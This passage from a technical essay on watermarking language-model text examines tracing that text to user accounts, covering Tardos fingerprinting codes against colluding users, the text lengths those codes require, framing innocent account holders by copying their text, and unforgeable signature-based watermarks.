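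Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026), in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*, use every token to help encode the whole identifier. Their software splits the vocabulary in two once for each bit and favours tokens that fall on the side matching the bit's value in many of the splits. The operator then reads each bit by majority vote across the tokens. They tested identifiers of 16, 32 and 64 bits in texts of 250 to 350 tokens from Llama 3.1 8B. With 32 bits, the operator read 70.7 percent of bits correctly after a tenth of the words were deleted, and 50.9 percent after another model paraphrased the text. Guessing would give 50 percent. If errors were independent, a rate of 70.7 percent would give a fully correct 32-bit identifier about once in 65,000 texts. Almost no complete identifier survived edits to a tenth of the words, under this scheme or the six others tested. Gloaguen and colleagues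 conclude that embedding long messages robustly in texts of these lengths, with little effect on quality, is still an open problem.

Neither scheme has a proof that the identifier survives repeated prompting, and neither is undetectable in the cryptographic sense. They also protect less well against false accusations. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that researchers usually test such schemes only on watermarked text, although many decoders return an identifier for any text. Janas and colleagues reject texts that are too far from every codeword, but in their 127-token tests they allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 1 percent. If every identifier belonged to an account, an operator who checked a million human-written texts at that rate could wrongly name an account up to 10,000 times.

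## Tracing text written by several colluding users

The proof that the operator reads an identifier correctly assumes that all the marked text came from one account, but many documents combine text from several. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, three people each draft part of a legal brief with a chatbot and merge the results. Scammers might also mix their outputs on purpose. In either case, the operator should be able to name at least one contributor and should never name anyone who didn't contribute.

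### How two identifiers make a third

Suppose the users of accounts 0011 and 0101 each generate many blocks and combine them in one text. Both identifiers start with 0 and end with 1, so the operator reads those two positions correctly. The identifiers differ at the second and third positions, so the detector finds the marks of both keys there. The extraction rule records a 0 whenever the detector finds the mark of the 0 key, so the operator reads 0001, the identifier of a third account whose owner had nothing to do with the text.

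Changing the rule to prefer 1s would only shift the blame to account 0111. The users need not intend harm or even know that a watermark exists. If every 28-bit identifier belonged to an account, a long enough mixture of text from two randomly chosen accounts would implicate an innocent account more than 99.9 percent of the time.

A group's feasible set contains the words its members could produce in this way. A word is feasible if its bit at every position matches that of at least one member. For 0011 and 0101, the feasible words are 0001, 0011, 0101 and 0111. Plain identifiers fail because feasible words are often other users' identifiers. With much longer codewords, the operator can leave nearly all words unassigned, but then needs a way to trace an unassigned word to the users who produced it.

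### Fingerprinting codes

Cryptographers first solved the problem of colluding users for pirated films. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos' Fingerprinting Scheme*, describe a method that Boneh and Shaw proposed in the 1990s. The distributor cuts a film into short segments, makes two almost identical versions of each, and gives every customer a different sequence of versions. Pirates who compare their copies can splice segments together, but they can use only the versions that at least one of them has.

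A fingerprinting code consists of one codeword per user and a tracing procedure with its own secret key. It is secure against c colluders if, for any feasible word that a group of up to c users produces, the procedure almost certainly identifies at least one member of the group and nobody outside it. The definition lets colluders see their own codewords, which users of an undetectable watermark could not learn. If each segment has only two versions, a small chance of error is unavoidable.

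Boneh and Shaw's code for large numbers of users needs codewords whose length grows with the fourth power of c. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced this to the square of c and proved that no code can do better by more than a constant factor. His code relies on random choices throughout. Let ε be the acceptable risk of accusing any particular innocent user, and let a be ln(1/ε), rounded up. The codewords have 100c²a bits, and the operator proceeds as follows:

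1. For each position, draw a secret probability p, usually close to 0 or close to 1.
2. Give each user a 1 at that position with probability p, independently of all other users.
3. After extracting a word from a suspicious text, consider the positions where it has a 1. Add √((1−p)/p) to the score of every user who also has a 1 there, and subtract √(p/(1−p)) from the score of every user who has a 0.
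4. Accuse each user whose total score exceeds 20ca.

The scores give more weight to rare matches. If p is 0.1, few users have a 1, so a user who shares a 1 with the suspicious text gains 3 points, while a user with a 0 loses only a third of a point. If p is 0.9, a user gains a third of a point for a match and loses 3 points for a mismatch.

An innocent user's codeword is unrelated to the text, so each position adds zero on average, with a variance of 1. The standard deviation of the total is at most 10c√a, so the threshold is at least 2√a standard deviations above zero, which is more than 12 when a is 40.

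Colluders cannot all keep their scores that low. When p is close to 1, they almost certainly all have a 1 and must output it, and likewise with 0 when p is close to 0. Tardos's distribution for p makes their average combined score depend only on the difference between these two extremes, whatever they output at other values of p. The combined score rises by at least 0.31 points per position on average, which comes to 31c²a over the whole codeword. If all c colluders stayed below the threshold, their combined score could not exceed 20c²a, so at least one of them almost certainly crosses it.

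### The multi-user watermark

Cohen and colleagues build their multi-user watermark by embedding a fingerprinting codeword instead of the plain identifier. At setup, the operator chooses the number of users n, the collusion bound c and the fraction δ of lost bits that the code must tolerate. The operator also generates the codewords, the tracing key and two zero-bit keys for each codeword position. The detection procedure extracts a word from the text and reports a watermark if it reads at least one bit. The tracing procedure passes the extracted word to the fingerprinting code, which returns the accused accounts. It makes no accusation if no watermark is detected.

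The main theorem covers groups of at most c users who may prompt as often as they like, adapt their prompts to earlier answers, and edit the results together. If the final text approximates at least k* blocks of their combined output, the tracing procedure almost certainly identifies at least one of them and no one outside the group. The theorem requires the zero-bit scheme to be undetectable, sound and adaptively robust, and the fingerprinting code to tolerate a fraction δ of erasures.

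Most of the proof carries over from the case of a single user. By soundness, the detector almost certainly finds no mark for a bit that no colluder has. Every bit that the operator reads therefore belongs to at least one colluder, and the extracted word is feasible apart from its erasures. The random choice of positions limits the number of erasures, so the operator can use the fingerprinting code to trace the word to a colluder. Blocks from all the colluders count towards the same total, so the colluders gain nothing by dividing the work among accounts.

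The method of Cohen and colleagues works because it marks each bit separately, so a mixture of blocks can yield only bits that someone in the group has. An arbitrary L-bit watermark would not be enough, because its usual guarantee covers text that carries one message, and it may return anything from a mixture of two.

Their extraction rule also discards some evidence. When the detector finds both marks at a position, more than one user almost certainly contributed, yet the rule records a 0. Cohen and colleagues suggest recording a special symbol there, tracing every word that fits the result, and accusing all the users identified. In the four-bit example, the operator would trace four words. The number of words doubles with each conflicting position, so this quickly becomes impractical unless someone designs a code that can use the symbols directly.

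### The price of resisting collusion

Cohen and colleagues give the length of Tardos's code as L = 100c² ln(n)λ bits for n users and c colluders. With 2^28 users, two colluders and λ = 20, L is about 155,000. Reading all of these bits takes L(ln L + λ) blocks, or about 5 million, compared with 654 blocks for a plain 28-bit identifier. With ten colluders, it takes 137 million blocks.

That formula overstates the required length. It multiplies ln n by λ, but Tardos's code length is proportional to ln(n/ε), where ε is the risk of accusing any innocent user. Setting ε to e^(−20) adds 20 to ln n instead of multiplying it by 20. The codeword then has 16,000 bits, and the text needs about 475,000 blocks. In *Optimal symmetric Tardos traitor tracing schemes*, Laarhoven and de Weger (2011) also score the positions where the extracted word has a 0, and prove that a constant of 23.79 can replace Tardos's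 100.

| Codeword length | Bits, c = 2 | Blocks, c = 2 | Bits, c = 10 | Blocks, c = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100c² ln(n)λ, as Cohen and colleagues state it | 155,000 | 5 million | 3.9 million | 137 million |
| 100c² ln(n/ε), rounded up, from Tardos | 16,000 | 475,000 | 400,000 | 13 million |
| 23.79c² ln(n/ε), from Laarhoven and de Weger | 3,750 | 106,000 | 94,000 | 2.9 million |

All these numbers come from formulas that are sufficient for a proof, and shorter codes may work in practice. In simulations, Blayer and Tassa found that a constant below 8 was usually enough. Even a constant of 8 would require about 35,000 blocks for two colluders. Each block in the scheme of Christ and colleagues would need 78,400 tokens, as calculated earlier, so the 106,000 blocks in the table come to more than 8 billion tokens. If a future zero-bit scheme could mark every 100 tokens, the same number of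 blocks would still take more than 10 million tokens. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a legal brief by three people, or for any other document that a small group is likely to write.

As with any long message, recovering only some of the bits takes much less text. Reading all 16,000 bits takes about 30 blocks per bit, but reading at least half of them takes only about 0.75. A code that still works with half its bits missing could therefore be almost 40 times as long without needing more text.

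Boneh, Kiayias and Montgomery published an erasure-tolerant code in 2010, based on Tardos's. Its length is C(c ln c)² ln(n)λ/(1−δ), where C is a constant. With δ = 1/2, the number of blocks is k = O(c² log²(c) log(n)λ). Recovering every bit of Tardos's code takes on the order of c² log(n)λ² blocks, given the code length that Cohen and colleagues use. The erasure-tolerant code replaces a factor of λ with log²(c), which grows much more slowly.

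This improvement may not help a real service. Cohen and colleagues describe C as very large but give no value for it. For two colluders among 2^28 users at λ = 20, the erasure-tolerant code would need fewer than 475,000 blocks only if C were below about 450. Cohen and colleagues think another published code is much more efficient, but say they could not work out its details to their satisfaction.

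### Quick to detect, slow to trace

Detection runs the zero-bit detector twice for each bit of the codeword. The codeword's length grows with the logarithm of the number of users, so doubling the number of users adds only about 277 bits to Tardos's code for two colluders. As in the underlying zero-bit scheme, a single block from any user is enough for detection, however many users colluded.

Cohen and colleagues say tracing and collusion resistance come "essentially for free" on top of detection. This holds for the number of blocks needed for detection and for how the running time grows with n, but the running time also grows with c². A plain 28-bit identifier takes 56 detector runs, while a 16,000-bit codeword takes 32,000. The false-alarm bound rises in proportion to the number of runs, to about one in 8,000 for the 10,000-bit text considered earlier, with λ = 128.

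Tracing takes time proportional to the number of accounts, because known fingerprinting codes compare the extracted word with every user's codeword. With 2^28 users and 16,000-bit codewords, this takes up to 4.3 trillion additions. An operator could do this for an occasional investigation but hardly for every suspicious message. Investigators who already have a list of suspects can compare the word with only those users' codewords. Without protection against collusion, the operator could read the identifier directly, without searching. Cohen and colleagues leave faster tracing as an open problem.

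### Limits of an accusation

The operator has to choose c before issuing any codewords, because their length depends on it. The bound applies to accounts rather than people. Similarly, Laarhoven and de Weger note that a film pirate who owns several marked copies counts as several users. If c is 10, the theorem does not cover one scammer using eleven accounts. Doubling c to allow for this roughly quadruples the length of text required.

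Innocent users can remain protected even when more than c users collude. The general definition of a fingerprinting code includes no guarantee for groups that large, but Blayer and Tassa restate a theorem of Tardos's showing that his code protects each innocent user against a coalition of any size. Only the guarantee of catching a culprit depends on c, so with this code a coalition that is too large would be more likely to escape than to get someone else accused.

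Even when the group's size is within the bound, the theorem guarantees only that one colluder will be identified. No scheme can guarantee more in general, because the group can always publish one member's output unchanged, and that text contains no trace of the others. The person identified may also be the least important member of the group.

Neither soundness nor the tracing theorem applies to a text that contains some marked blocks but fewer than k*. Soundness covers only text that is independent of the keys. The word extracted from such a text may have more erasures than the code can tolerate, and the formal definition then allows the tracing procedure to name anyone. In a footnote, Cohen and colleagues suggest accusing nobody if more than a share δ of the bits is unreadable. This works because every bit the operator does read almost certainly belongs to a contributor. The code can therefore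 trace any word that passes this check, however few blocks the text contains. Cohen and colleagues consider the check unnecessary for any code that is not contrived.

The operator will then sometimes know that the model wrote a text but be unable to name an account, as happened in the GPT-2 tests by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues also prove that no attribution method can always prevent this for watermarks that shift each token's probabilities only slightly.

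### Blaming someone by copying their text

Suppose Alice uses the model to write a long market report and publishes it. A scammer who has no account copies most of it into a fraudulent prospectus. If the copied text contains enough blocks, the tracing procedure correctly identifies Alice's account as the one that generated the text, but Alice did not write the prospectus or send it to anyone.

The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that all the marked text the adversary sees comes from the colluders' own accounts. The scammer fits that assumption only if Alice counts as a colluder, and the theorem then holds even if she is accused. Copying also undermines the proof that Tardos's code protects innocent users, because the proof requires the extracted word to be independent of their codewords. An operator would need other evidence, such as account logs or payment records, before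 treating the account holder as the sender. In *Pin It on Anyone* (October 2026), Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda tested five practical multi-bit watermarking schemes on four models and showed that attackers could also redirect the identifiers to other accounts.

Song and Shahabi attribute the problem to the definition of soundness. They call its requirement of independence from the key "too narrow" because hardly anyone can now avoid machine-written text. A person who has read watermarked answers is no longer independent of the key, even if they write everything afterwards themselves.

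Under their ledger-based definition, the detector is wrong if it flags any text that is not attributable, even if the writer has seen many marked answers and tested drafts on the detector. They also ask for stability over time, meaning that if a text is not attributable when someone writes it, the model's later answers should almost never make it attributable.

Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, construct a watermark that meets a requirement of this kind. They call a watermark unforgeable if no efficient attacker who can query the marked model can produce text that passes verification but is far from every answer the model gave them. An ordinary digital signature would prevent forgery, but changing a single bit of the text would invalidate it, so their scheme instead signs a hash, a short digest that lets the verifier test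 whether two passages are close. The model writes in blocks of fixed size and hides the signature of each block in the next one. To verify a passage, the detector reads the signature from one block and checks that the block before it is close to what the model signed.

The detector can also recover the original wording of the signed blocks. If someone changed a few words of Alice's report to turn a warning into a recommendation, the detector might still accept the altered passage, but an investigator could compare it with the recovered original to see the changes. The scheme also prevents an attacker from studying Alice's published text and composing something quite different that carries her mark.

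The guarantee does not prevent copying. A watermark that survives light editing must also accept a close copy made by someone else. Recovery shows what the model wrote but not who pasted it into the prospectus. The guarantee also does not cover the last block of each verified passage, and Lin and colleagues' construction handles only substitutions, so the mark is not guaranteed to survive added or deleted words. Finally, the scheme attributes text to a key, not to one of many accounts that share a set of keys. Giving every account its own key would again require searching through all the keys, which Cohen and colleagues set out to avoid.
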